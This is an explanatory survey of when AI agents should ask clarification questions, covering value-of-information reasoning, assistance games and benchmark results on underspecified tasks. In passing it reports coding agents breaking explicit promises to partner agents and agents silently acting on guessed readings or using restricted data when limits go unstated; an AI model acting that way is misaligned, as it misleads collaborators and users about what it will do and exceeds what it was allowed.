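# Clarification-seeking by AI agents: when asking helps coordination, and why agents often do not ask

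## What a clarification question is and what it can settle

A clarification request is a question that an AI agent puts to a user, or to another agent, to settle what a task is or what a partner knows, wants or plans. The agent runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, including commands for other software. The model can act only through the software around it, called the harness, which assembles what the model reads at each step, runs the tools it calls, and carries messages in and out. Asking depends on both the model and the harness, since a question is useless if the harness never delivers it. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 48 tasks on every pairing of five models and four harnesses. How often agents asked questions varied more between harnesses than between models, though a single harness accounts for most of that spread.

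Suppose a user tells an agent to prepare the first-quarter report, and a second agent with access to the accounts supplies the figures. The company's fiscal year begins on 1 April, so "first quarter" may mean January to March (the calendar quarter) or April to June (the fiscal quarter). Either set of figures looks plausible, and no error message will appear if the agent uses the wrong set.

The agent can ask, investigate, or assume one reading and carry on. To investigate, it might open last year's report to see which months that report covered. An agent that assumes openly writes "April to June" at the top of the page, where the user can easily catch a mistake. An agent makes a silent assumption when it acts on one reading without asking or saying so. The assumption is just as likely to be wrong as an open one, but the error is much harder to find.

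Asking has drawbacks, so it is not always the careful choice. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), who present *LHAW*, a method for removing information from complete tasks, list three: a question interrupts a person, it delays the work, and too many questions reduce the user's trust. An agent is over-asking if, for example, its question is already answered by last year's report in the same folder. Whether a question is worth these drawbacks depends on how much better the agent would act with the answer.

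*AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 516 test tasks involving everyday apps, defines exactly when an agent needs to ask the user a question. It describes a task as a tuple (*I*, *S*₀, *E*, *K*): the instruction, the starting state of the environment, the function that scores the result, and the set of facts that only the user holds. If *K* is empty, the instruction and the environment contain everything the agent needs; otherwise, the agent is missing something it can get only by asking. In practice, deciding whether to ask is difficult because the agent cannot see *K* and has to judge whether further searching would succeed.

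Pu and colleagues studied the same question experimentally. They removed details from complete tasks, ran agents on each altered version several times, and sorted the versions by outcome. They called a gap "outcome-critical" if every run failed, "divergent" if some runs succeeded and the results varied, and "benign" if agents reliably filled it in. Of 233 altered office tasks, 146 were outcome-critical, 54 divergent and 15 benign. These proportions partly reflect the procedure, which favoured removing details that were important and hard to guess. The remaining 18 had become different but complete tasks. For example, removing the ages from "find all users between 18 and 34" leaves a clear request for all users, so no agent could detect the gap from the wording.

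### Uncertainty about the task and about the partner

The agent writing the quarterly report is unsure about two things. It doesn't know what the user means by "first quarter", which is task uncertainty, or not knowing what result the user wants, from which inputs, or within which limits. It also doesn't know which months the second agent added up, which is partner uncertainty, or not knowing what a collaborator knows, intends, will do or means by its messages. If the user replies "fiscal", that resolves only the task uncertainty. The agent now knows which report to write, but may still fill it with January-to-March totals because its partner labelled a column "Q1" and meant the calendar quarter. To settle that, the agent has to ask its partner which months the column covers.

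An agent can therefore be uncertain about its partner even when its own task is fully specified. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of coding agents two features to add to the same codebase. Each agent received a full description of its own feature, with examples, but could not see its partner's. The features were compatible, since the researchers had written a joint solution that passed all the tests, but the separate reference solutions conflicted in 77.3% of the tasks. Although the agents could message each other at any time, pairs built on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, around half the rate of one agent doing both features.

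The single agent worked from the same two descriptions in the same codebase, so vague instructions cannot explain the gap between it and the pairs. The members of a pair lacked knowledge of each other's work, and Khatua and colleagues trace many failures to wrong expectations about what the partner planned or had seen. They also found agents breaking explicit promises, which a clarification question would probably not have prevented. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but any two agents with separate instructions start without knowing each other's work.

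Some common software makes that position permanent. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for messages between independent agents, aims to let them work together "without needing access to each other's internal state". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this means that one agent sees nothing of the other's tools, memory, model or internal plan. It receives a card describing what the other agent can do, an identifier for the task, and the states the task passes through. Under such a protocol, the reporting agent cannot look up how its partner calculated the totals, so it has to ask unless the figures arrive with dates attached.

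### Four kinds of missing information

Pu and colleagues studied failures on 33 office tasks and identified four kinds of information that a request may fail to specify. Each kind can be ambiguous, meaning the wording supports several reasonable readings, or missing, meaning the request does not mention it. The table applies this scheme to the quarterly report.

| Kind | What is unclear | Ambiguous | Missing |
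|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The final product, or what counts as finished | "Sum up the quarter": a one-page note or a full set of tables? | The user forwards the figures and does not say what to produce |
| Input | The data, file, system or tool to use | "Use the latest figures", when the folder holds a draft and a revision | The user names no source |
| Constraint | Rules, thresholds, methods and limits | "List the top customers": by revenue or by number of orders? | The user does not mention that salary data is off limits |
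| Context | Background knowledge, jargon and unspoken requirements | "First quarter": fiscal or calendar? | The user does not say who will read the report |

These categories can overlap. "Quarter" belongs under context because its meaning depends on the company's own usage, but a reader who took it as a limit on dates could reasonably call it a constraint. Huang and colleagues use only three categories and count inputs as part of context, so "context" is broader in their results than in *LHAW*. Definitions of "underspecification" also vary. Pu and colleagues use it only for missing information and treat ambiguity as a separate problem, while Huang and colleagues use it for both. The wider sense suits the running example better. In that sense, a task is underspecified if it leaves out something the agent needs to do it as intended, or leaves that thing open to several readings.

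Ambiguity may be harder for agents to notice than missing information. When Pu and colleagues replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident and wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could leave an obvious gap. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 25.0% with an ambiguous goal and 12.5% with a missing goal. The lower score for missing goals doesn't necessarily mean they were harder to notice, because nobody answered the agents' questions, and an agent that stopped to ask a sensible one was usually counted as having failed. To estimate how much answers might have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same system's average on the complete task. On that estimate, agents did better with missing goals (36.6%) than with ambiguous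 ones (31.6%). They still did worse with missing context or constraints than with ambiguous ones, so the advantage of an obvious gap seems to hold for goals and perhaps not for much else.

Missing constraints affect agents differently from other missing information. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, but none of those runs respected the restrictions. This was partly because the test held agents to rules that the request no longer stated. The result still shows why missing constraints are dangerous. An agent without a goal tends to stall, which alerts the user, but an agent that doesn't know salary data is off limits will deliver a finished report that includes it.

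### Grounding: how people check understanding

People deal with such gaps constantly, and the standard account of how they do so comes from the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*. It starts from common ground, which is what collaborators know and know that they share. Grounding is the joint process by which they add to it. In one recorded conversation, a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and then she answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had presented his question when he finished saying it, but had not yet succeeded in asking it. The contribution was complete once Barbara had accepted it by showing that she understood what he meant, and her clarification request was part of that acceptance.

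How well a message must be understood depends on its purpose. Clark and Brennan's standard is that both parties believe it has been understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A listener needs only the gist of gossip but every digit of a telephone number, and in the British directory-enquiry calls they cite, customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time. The two agents can say "first quarter" when chatting about whether business is improving, but they need dates for a published table.

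People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a next remark that fits, or continued attention, rather than treating the absence of complaint as proof. They also try to minimize the work that both parties do together, which is why a speaker will often offer a rough description in a questioning tone and let the listener correct it. A short request followed by one question can take the pair less work than a long request that foresees everything, so a clarification request is no sign that the original instruction was defective.

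The effort needed to correct a misunderstanding depends on the medium. Face to face, a speaker can see at once that a listener is puzzled. An email writer can't, and correcting a misunderstanding takes another round of messages, so by Clark and Brennan's reasoning writers should put more effort into getting the message right before sending it. Messages between software agents resemble email in this respect. If the comparison holds, writing "Q1 (April to June)" the first time should take less effort than clarifying "Q1" afterwards.

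Positive evidence of understanding can still mislead. In the MapTask recordings, one person describes a route to another whose map differs slightly, and neither sees the other's map. *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue* (Li, Gatt and Poesio, 2025) shows a case in which the describer's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. The follower agrees to go to the parked van but has the wrong van in mind. Full misunderstandings were rare among some 13,000 references to landmarks, but duplicated landmarks regularly produced this kind of mismatch. GPT-5 labelled the references, so the counts depend on its interpretation of the transcripts. The word "quarter" can cause the same problem. If the second agent's database holds only calendar quarters, "Q1" has one possible meaning there and the agent has no reason to ask. Its quick "done" then looks like understanding. The reporting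 agent can see both readings, so it is the one in a position to ask.

People can also need to ask a clarification question when they aren't short of instructions. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game*, Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded 18 pairs of people playing a puzzle game over a voice call. The players began each puzzle with roughly the same knowledge and abilities, but each saw the scene from a different place, so when one gave a direction without naming the object it referred to, the other had to ask.

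### Permission, progress and refusal

Several other kinds of message look like clarification requests but serve different purposes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to return a shirt and buy it in a larger size. The agent finds several shirts in the order history and asks which one to return, which is a clarification question. It then finds that the larger size is out of stock, tells the user that the goal can't be met, and asks what they would like instead. Finally, it finds that the price has gone up and asks for approval before paying, because it knows exactly what to do and lacks only permission.

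An agent that reports progress ("the revenue table is finished") is not asking for anything. A refusal ends the work, but if the agent reports that a size is out of stock, the user can still change the goal. Google Cloud's documentation for agent tasks separates several of these messages, with different states for tasks that need information, need authentication, are in progress, or have been rejected by the agent. Authentication covers only part of permission, since the agent can't learn from a valid password whether the user accepts a higher price.

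Huang and colleagues count a request for permission as clarification, but Chen and colleagues treat the two separately. Two studies of identical behaviour can therefore report different ask rates, meaning the share of runs in which an agent asks at least one question.

### Where the process can fail

Pu and colleagues used a language model to sort the faults in agents' questions into seven categories, including poor wording, the wrong target, bad timing and misreading the reply. Khatua and colleagues add faults on the receiving side, such as not answering direct questions. These faults can arise at six successive points.

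1. Noticing. The agent reads "first quarter" and registers only one meaning, so no question can follow.
2. Deciding. It registers both meanings and guesses anyway, or it asks when last year's report would have settled the matter.
3. Wording. "Which quarter do you mean?" invites the answer "the first". The commonest fault that Pu and colleagues found was a question that bundled several into one.
4. Timing. The question reaches the second agent after the report has gone out.
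5. Being answered. The partner ignores the question, does not know, or replies to a different one.
6. Using the answer. The reply is "fiscal", and the table still covers January to March.

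## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

An agent that has noticed both readings of "first quarter" still has to decide whether to ask which one is meant. Decision theory has had a standard method for this since the 1960s. The agent compares how well it can expect to do if it decides now with how well it can expect to do if it hears an answer first. The difference is the value of information, and an ideal agent asks whenever that value exceeds the cost of asking.

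### The calculation

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this rule to agents that run on language models. The agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each reading of the request, and chooses among a set of final actions. A utility function assigns a number to each action under each reading, and averaging those numbers by the probabilities gives the action's expected utility. V is the expected utility of the best action available, so it changes with what the agent believes. For a question *q*,

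VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y* | *q*) × V(after *y*) − V(now)

where the sum runs over the possible answers *y*. Subtracting *c*, the cost of one question, gives the net value. The agent asks whichever question has the highest net value, updates its belief when it hears the answer, and starts again. Once no question has a net value above zero, it acts.

Suppose the reporting agent gives the fiscal reading a probability of 0.7 and the calendar reading 0.3. A report on the right quarter is worth 1 and a report on the wrong one is worth −1. If the agent acts now, it picks the fiscal quarter, with an expected value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. If it first asks a user who always answers correctly, it will write the right report, which is worth 1. The question is therefore worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 before subtracting its cost.

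Now suppose the agent has to ask a partner that names the right quarter only 80% of the time. Following the answer yields 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, so the question is worth 0.2. With a partner that is right 70% of the time, following the answer yields 0.4, which the agent could have had without asking. The reply "calendar" would only bring the two readings level. If the partner is less accurate still, the agent should pick the fiscal quarter even after hearing "calendar", so no answer changes its choice and the question is worth nothing. (The value rises again only if the partner is wrong more than 70% of the time and the agent knows it, because the agent can then do the opposite.)

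Higher stakes and the option of doing nothing both change the result. If a wrong report has a utility of −9, perhaps because the company publishes it, acting on the fiscal reading has an expected utility of 0.7 − 2.7 = −2. A reliable answer raises that to 1, a gain of 3 for an agent that must deliver something. An agent that may do nothing, for a utility of 0, gains only 1 from the same answer.

| Situation | Best without asking | Expected with an answer | Value of the question |
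|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong report costs 1, reliable answer | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Same, partner right 80% of the time | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Same, partner right 70% of the time | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong report costs 9, agent must act, reliable answer | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong report costs 9, agent may do nothing, reliable answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Same, partner right 80% of the time | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the agent does nothing after hearing "calendar" and expects almost no profit from acting after hearing "fiscal". When mistakes are very expensive, an answer from a moderately reliable partner can be nearly worthless, and the agent needs a better source.

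When there are two possible readings, the answer is reliable, and the agent must act, the value of asking is the probability of being wrong times the gap in value between a right and a wrong report. With a 0.3 probability of being wrong, that is 0.6 if the gap is 2 and 3 if the gap is 10. If a question costs 0.1, the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure in the first case and more than 99% sure in the second. A fixed rule, such as asking whenever confidence is below 90%, therefore suits only some combinations of stakes and cost. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Proactive Service Agents* that, for agents that offer help unprompted, a fixed threshold on the probability that the user needs help is optimal only under special conditions.

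V(now) covers everything the agent could do without asking. If the agent could settle the matter from last year's report without any effort, V(now) is already 1, so the question adds nothing and asking it is over-asking by this calculation. The agent could also put both quarters in the report. If the user would find that slightly tedious but usable, with a value of, say, 0.8 under either reading, a reliable answer adds only 0.2.

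Ignoring the cost of asking, an answer can't make a sensible agent worse off on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known proof of this to questions that change only what the agent knows. The agent's possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each answer is, average out to its present one. If it kept its original action whatever the answer, it would therefore expect the same result on average as it does now. It gains from asking only if some answer would make it switch to an action that then looks better.

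### Assistance games

The calculation assumes that the agent wants what the user wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this assumption as a game, now called an assistance game. A human and a robot both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows at the start what earns it. The robot has to learn this from what the human does.

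*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) defines the game as a tuple ⟨*S*, {*A*ᴴ, *A*ᴿ}, *T*, {Θ, *r*}, *P*₀, γ⟩. *S* is the set of states, *A*ᴴ and *A*ᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot, and *T* gives the probability of each next state. Θ is the set of possible objectives, and *r* is the reward, which depends on the state, both players' actions and the true objective θ. *P*₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and objectives, and γ discounts later rewards. In the running example, θ is either "fiscal" or "calendar". The user knows which, and the agent starts with a probability of 0.7 for "fiscal" and 0.3 for "calendar".

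In this game, asking a question is an action like any other, and the robot asks when doing so leads to more reward later. The human also has a reason to be informative, since a better-informed robot earns more for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as though working alone is not playing optimally, and that the best joint strategies can include active teaching. For instance, a user might attach last year's report only to show the agent what "quarter" means in the company. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) made larger games solvable in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found such teaching in the solutions.

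Once a designer fixes a model of how the human behaves, the game becomes a planning problem for the agent alone, with the human's objective as a hidden part of the state. Realistic tasks are still too complex to solve exactly, and some approximations produce an agent that never asks. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant that resolves ambiguous instructions from context. When a person puts three plates on a table and says "Could you get the forks and knives?", the assistant infers that it should bring three of each. In a puzzle game, it gave the person's true goal an average probability of 0.74 when it used both the instruction and the person's actions, compared with 0.55 from the instruction alone and 0.31 from the actions alone. In one puzzle, "unlock the red door"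 could refer to either of two doors, and the assistant chose the one that led to both of the likely goals.

Each of these inferences makes a question unnecessary. But this assistant could not have asked one, and its planner would have given it no reason to. The planner calculates the cost of reaching each possible goal as though that goal were already known, then averages those costs. This calculation treats the uncertainty as resolved after the next step, so it assigns no value to information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that an assistant that asks questions would need to plan over its own future beliefs.

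### Estimating the value with a language model

Dong and colleagues plan one step ahead in that way and use a language model to estimate the probabilities. The model assigns a probability to each reading and proposes a few questions. For each question, it predicts how the user would answer under each reading, which gives the chance of each answer. For each possible answer, it then re-estimates the probabilities of the readings as if the user had given that answer. The agent may ask only yes/no or multiple-choice questions, which keeps the list of answers finite. The researchers supply the utilities and the penalty for asking a question.

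They tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash on four tasks: guessing one of 100 animals, choosing among 15 diagnoses, predicting which of three flights a user would prefer, and shopping from a request with its details removed. The reward for a correct answer was 1 in the animal task and 10 in the diagnosis task. The four baselines were never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

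The published scores for the two guessing tasks are consistent with adding the scores from ten animal games and one diagnosis, then subtracting a penalty for each question. On that reading, a perfect score before penalties would be 20. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, the value-of-information agent scored 14.14, the best confidence threshold scored 11.49, and the longest fixed schedule, with up to 20 questions per game, scored 14.40. At a penalty of 0.05, long fixed schedules became wasteful, and the value-of-information agent led by 9.07 to 8.30. Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best baseline in 18 of 20 conditions. The comparison favours the baselines, because they picked each baseline's best setting after seeing the results, which a real deployment could not do.

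The method did worst when questions were expensive. In a series of tests with Gemini-2.5-Flash, it was 1.36 ahead of the best baseline at a price of 0.05 but 0.90 behind at 0.10. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. An agent with accurate estimates should not, on average, do worse by following the rule than by staying silent, so this one must have overestimated what its questions were worth. (The absolute scores deserve some caution, since two of the paper's tables give 8.64 and 7.38 for what appears to be the same condition.)

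Dong and colleagues also use two games to show that their value-of-information method responds to stakes. In the animal game, the method stopped after eight questions with a correct answer, though it was only 55% confident. A 90% confidence threshold would have led to seventeen questions. In the medical game, the agent using the threshold stopped at a wrong diagnosis after nine questions, while the value-of-information agent continued to thirteen and changed its diagnosis. The averages support the claim less clearly. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the method asked more questions per animal game than the 90% threshold did (11.5 against 8.5), even though little was at stake. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, it asked fewer.

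Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' system, REVOIR, uses a language model to write five hypotheses about what the user wants, rather than relying on a fixed list of interpretations. The model scores each hypothesis from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. It then drafts five questions, simulates an answer to each question under each hypothesis, and estimates how good its reply would be after that answer. A message has no penalty up to a word limit that the user sets, and the penalty rises to 1 at twice that limit. REVOIR asks a question when the expected result of asking, after penalties, is better than that of acting.

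It also accounts for corrections, which Dong and colleagues leave out. If the user will look at the report and send it back when it covers the wrong quarter, the agent can find out what the user meant by acting. A question has a cost every time, but a correction is needed only in the 30% of cases where the agent guesses wrong. If a question costs 0.1, guessing first is therefore better as long as a correction costs less than about 0.33. That holds only if the user notices the mistake, so an agent that guesses first should state its assumption.

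Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the final answer from 0 to 1. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, answering immediately scored 0.495, and an agent that rephrased the correct answer after seeing it scored 0.619, so there was little room for improvement. REVOIR scored between 0.537 with 1.9 questions and 0.553 with 5.6, depending on the word limit. ReAct, a common method in which the model reasons in writing before each step and decides whether to ask, scored 0.541 with 3.8 questions and used a fraction of the computation. For this model, then, REVOIR could ask fewer questions than ReAct, but its answers were hardly better.

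It had a clearer advantage with newer models. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked questions under ReAct, and its answers suffered. Setting it to reason harder did not help, as it asked very few questions above the "low" setting. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to check whether the request is clear.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was an exception. It scored higher when it answered immediately than with any of the interactive methods, because it tended to cover every reading of the question at once. When asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, it listed the actors from four versions. The calculation above would subtract the effort of reading such an answer, but the grading did not penalize length.

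The second test was a simulated kitchen, where an agent cooks for a user with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when its prompt included examples of other users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask clarification questions for this task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an agent that asked at every opportunity, but REVOIR asked one eleventh as many questions.

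When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct wrong answers, REVOIR appropriately asked fewer questions. With Llama-3.1-8B at a middling word limit, it went from 3.95 questions per conversation to 1.73 questions and 1.34 corrections. At the tightest limit it also asked fewer questions, but the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.94 to 2.24. The other methods asked more questions when corrections were available, which makes little sense if corrections take little effort.

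No real users took part in either study, but Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked their simulated user against nine people, who read finished conversations and judged whether the last answer would have satisfied them. The simulation's judgments matched theirs in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. It rejected answers more often than they did, which probably makes the measured need for clarification somewhat too high.

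### Reducing uncertainty and improving the decision

Many methods use expected information gain to choose questions. This is the average amount by which an answer reduces the agent's uncertainty, measured as entropy in bits. Entropy is 0 when the agent is sure and 1 when two readings are equally likely. Information gain can be calculated without assigning values to good and bad outcomes, and it can also serve as a reward in training, but it can rank questions in the wrong order.

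The agent's probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the quarter. Suppose the agent also thinks the user is equally likely to read the report on a phone or a laptop, and the report looks the same on both. A reliable answer about the device would remove a full bit of uncertainty, so an agent that maximizes information gain would ask about the device first, even though the answer would not change the report. An answer from the partner who is right 70% of the time removes about 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the quarter on average, but it is also worth nothing because the agent will write the fiscal report either way.

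Nguyen-Hien and colleagues show that information gain is a special case of their method, REVOIR, that rewards the agent for certainty and does not penalize questions. For their comparison, they gave the information-gain version the same message costs as REVOIR, so the two differed only in what they tried to maximize. With Llama-3.1-8B, the information-gain version asked up to nine questions per conversation and never reached a score of 0.54, while REVOIR reached 0.553 with 5.6 questions. The information-gain version kept asking after its answers had stopped improving. A simpler version that asked until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level did worse still. With GPT-5.4-mini, both alternatives came close to REVOIR in answer quality but needed 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. Knowing what the user means usually helps in answering a factual question, so it is not surprising that information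 gain mostly wasted the user's time there and did less harm to the answers.

### Whether people weigh uncertainty and cost

The rule describes an ideal agent, and people might behave differently. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) used two experiments to test this. In the first, 125 participants read short scenes. In one scene, a customer walks into a bar and asks "What drinks do you have?" The bartender can list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wants. Across versions of the scene, the bar has either four drinks or eight, and the bartender either has no idea which kind the customer wants or is almost sure.

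With eight drinks, participants chose the clarification question more often when they were unsure what the customer wanted. With four drinks, uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list everything. A short complete list, like a report that covers both quarters, is good enough whichever meaning was intended, so asking adds little.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how far the best available action falls short, on average, of what full information would have allowed. This equals the value of a perfectly reliable answer. The reporting agent that picks the fiscal quarter has a regret of 0 with probability 0.7 and 2 with probability 0.3, which averages 0.6, as before. In their model, the chance that a person asks rises smoothly as expected regret passes a threshold. Their fitted values imply an expected regret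 of 0.32 for an unsure bartender with a long list and 0.17 for a confident one. With the short list it is 0.11 for both, so uncertainty should matter only when the list is long.

The model predicted reasonably well how often people asked, and leaving out either uncertainty or cost made its predictions worse. It did not fit all the answers, partly because participants who did not ask tended to favour the kind of drink the scene mentioned last.

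In the second experiment, 120 people responded to requests such as "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three closed cabinets. They rated how likely they were to take each of several actions, from 0 to 100. The rating for asking rose by about 20 points when there were two cabinets instead of one, but did not rise further with a third. The rating for opening a cabinet without asking fell by about 26 points with the second cabinet and about 8 more with the third. A mistake would be minor in some scenes and serious in others, such as when the request was to break down a door with a sledgehammer. The rating for asking was only 4.5 points higher when a mistake would be serious.

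The rule predicts this jump and plateau if the cost of asking is low, because once a question is worth more than it costs, further uncertainty doesn't change whether one should ask it. The same reasoning might explain why stakes mattered so little. The evidence is limited, though, because participants said what they would do in imagined scenes, where a question cost them nothing, and Tsvilodub and colleagues did not vary the cost of asking in either experiment. People do seem to weigh uncertainty against the cost of acting, but these experiments did not test how they weigh the annoyance of the question itself.

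### When the assumptions fail

That cost is also the least reliable number in the calculation for software agents. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same cost, and their results reversed between a cost of 0.05 and one of 0.10, a difference that no user could report with any confidence. REVOIR assigns no cost to short messages, although a five-word question at a bad moment can be more disruptive than a long one at a good moment. Tang and colleagues separate the costs of interruption, of answering, of repairing a mistaken action and of lost privacy. Answers can also become less useful while the agent waits for them. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that some of these costs have no common unit, since an overlong answer wastes time while a broken door is lasting damage.

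A designer can avoid the abstract scale by comparing frequencies. Over ten requests like the one in the running example, an agent that always asks interrupts the user ten times and prevents three wrong reports. Asking is worthwhile if the user would accept three or four interruptions to avoid one wrong report, and most people could say whether they would. This comparison does not apply to permission. Tang and colleagues treat authorization as a fixed limit on what the agent may do, so no expected benefit can justify an action the user has not allowed.

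The partner may also be unavailable or not know the answer. An assistance game assumes that the human fully knows the objective, and Malik and colleagues' faster method depends on this assumption, but a real user may not have decided which quarter to report. If there is only an even chance of a useful reply, the question in the running example is worth 0.3 instead of 0.6, while the cost of asking stays the same. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulated users who brushed off a fifth of the questions with replies like "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR does not account for such replies, but it still gave the best answers when it had only one chance to respond. If the partner is another software agent, it has its own instructions and may not share the objective. It may then lack the incentive to be informative, which comes from the shared reward.

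Both methods look only one step ahead, so they can undervalue asking unreliable partners. Asking one partner who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, so an agent that considers questions one at a time never asks. But if two such partners make their errors independently and both say "calendar", the calendar reading becomes the more likely one, with probability 0.7. Consulting both is worth about 0.17. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their estimate and leave longer planning to future work.

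The probabilities must also be roughly right. An agent that is 95% confident but would be correct only 70% of the time values the question at 0.1 instead of 0.6, and won't ask if the cost is 0.15. Dong and colleagues compared their models' confidence in their top choice with how often that choice was correct. The match was reasonable for animals and poorer for diagnoses, where a mistake would matter more. REVOIR's weights are only scores that a language model gives its own hypotheses. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues preferred these scores to the probabilities the model assigns to words, which can shift with a typo or the length of the text.

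Finally, the agent's list of possible readings has to include the right one. Suppose the company has just been taken over and the user means the first three months under the new owner. The agent asks "Do you mean the fiscal quarter?", the user truthfully says no, and the agent concludes with certainty that it should report January to March. An open question or a third option such as "something else" would have avoided this. REVOIR has some protection because its model can write new hypotheses after each reply, whereas the agents that Dong and colleagues tested choose from a set that the researchers fixed in advance.

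An agent that considers only one reading gives it a probability of 1, so under the rule every question about the quarter has zero value. The agent is therefore following the rule when it assumes that reading without asking. It would not ask even if a wrong report would do more harm or asking were easier.

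## Finding out whether an agent notices that information is missing

An agent that sees only one meaning in "first quarter" can produce the same report as an agent that sees both meanings and guesses, but the two need different remedies. Telling the first agent to ask whenever it is unsure achieves little, because it isn't unsure. It has to learn to check requests for gaps, or a separate agent has to check them. The second agent already has a reason to ask, so a developer can adjust its instructions, its training or how heavily it weighs the drawbacks of asking.

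To tell them apart, a developer can write two versions of a request, one with "first quarter" and one with "April to June", and run both several times. The "April to June" version is complete and serves as a control, because an agent that reports a gap in both versions hasn't detected anything.

| What the developer finds | Likely fault | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fails even with "April to June" | The task is too hard for it | Its ability at the task |
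| When asked, it calls both versions unclear, or neither | It can't recognize the gap | Training, or a separate checker |
| When asked, it tells the versions apart, but its reasoning never mentions the gap | It probably doesn't check unprompted | A checking step before it acts |
| Its reasoning mentions the gap, and it guesses anyway | It notices and doesn't ask | Instructions, rewards, the cost of asking |

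### Recognizing ambiguity when asked about it

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared what models say about a question with what they do when they have to answer it. They sampled 1,000 factual questions from the AmbigQA dataset, 575 of them ambiguous and 425 clear. One of their ambiguous examples is "Who played Annie?", since different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions.

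Ten models received every question twice. The first time, they only had to answer it. The second time, the prompt included an explanation of what makes a question ambiguous, and the models had to label the question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". GPT-5-nano then recorded whether each first-round reply contained an answer, a refusal or a clarification question.

Nine of the ten models labelled between 55% and 80% of the ambiguous questions correctly. When they had to answer those questions, the same nine asked for clarification between 0.2% and 4.9% of the time. The table gives the results for six of the models.

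| Model | Called ambiguous: ambiguous questions | Called ambiguous: clear questions | Asked: ambiguous questions | Asked: clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 2.8% |

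The second column of figures shows that the models were worse at recognizing ambiguity than the first column suggests. Qwen2.5-14B called almost as many clear questions ambiguous as ambiguous ones, so its 69.7% mostly reflects a readiness to say "ambiguous" when a prompt raises the possibility. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. They evidently recognized some of the ambiguity but still hardly ever asked for clarification.

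The labelling prompt may also have led the models to recognize ambiguities they would have missed while answering a question such as "Who played Annie?". The experiment therefore shows that some models can recognize an ambiguity when told to look for one and don't ask about it when answering, but it doesn't show whether they noticed it while answering. The first prompt also told the models to answer, and nobody was there to reply if they asked a question. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards direct answers because human raters find them helpful, but they did not test this.

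GPT-5-nano's labels are not entirely consistent either. For GPT-4.1, it found an answer in 99.5% of replies to ambiguous questions, no refusals, and a question in 0.3%, yet it classed only 91.7% as answers and nothing else. Even if every unexplained case were an overlooked question, GPT-4.1 would have asked less than a tenth of the time. (All ten models date from 2025 or earlier.)

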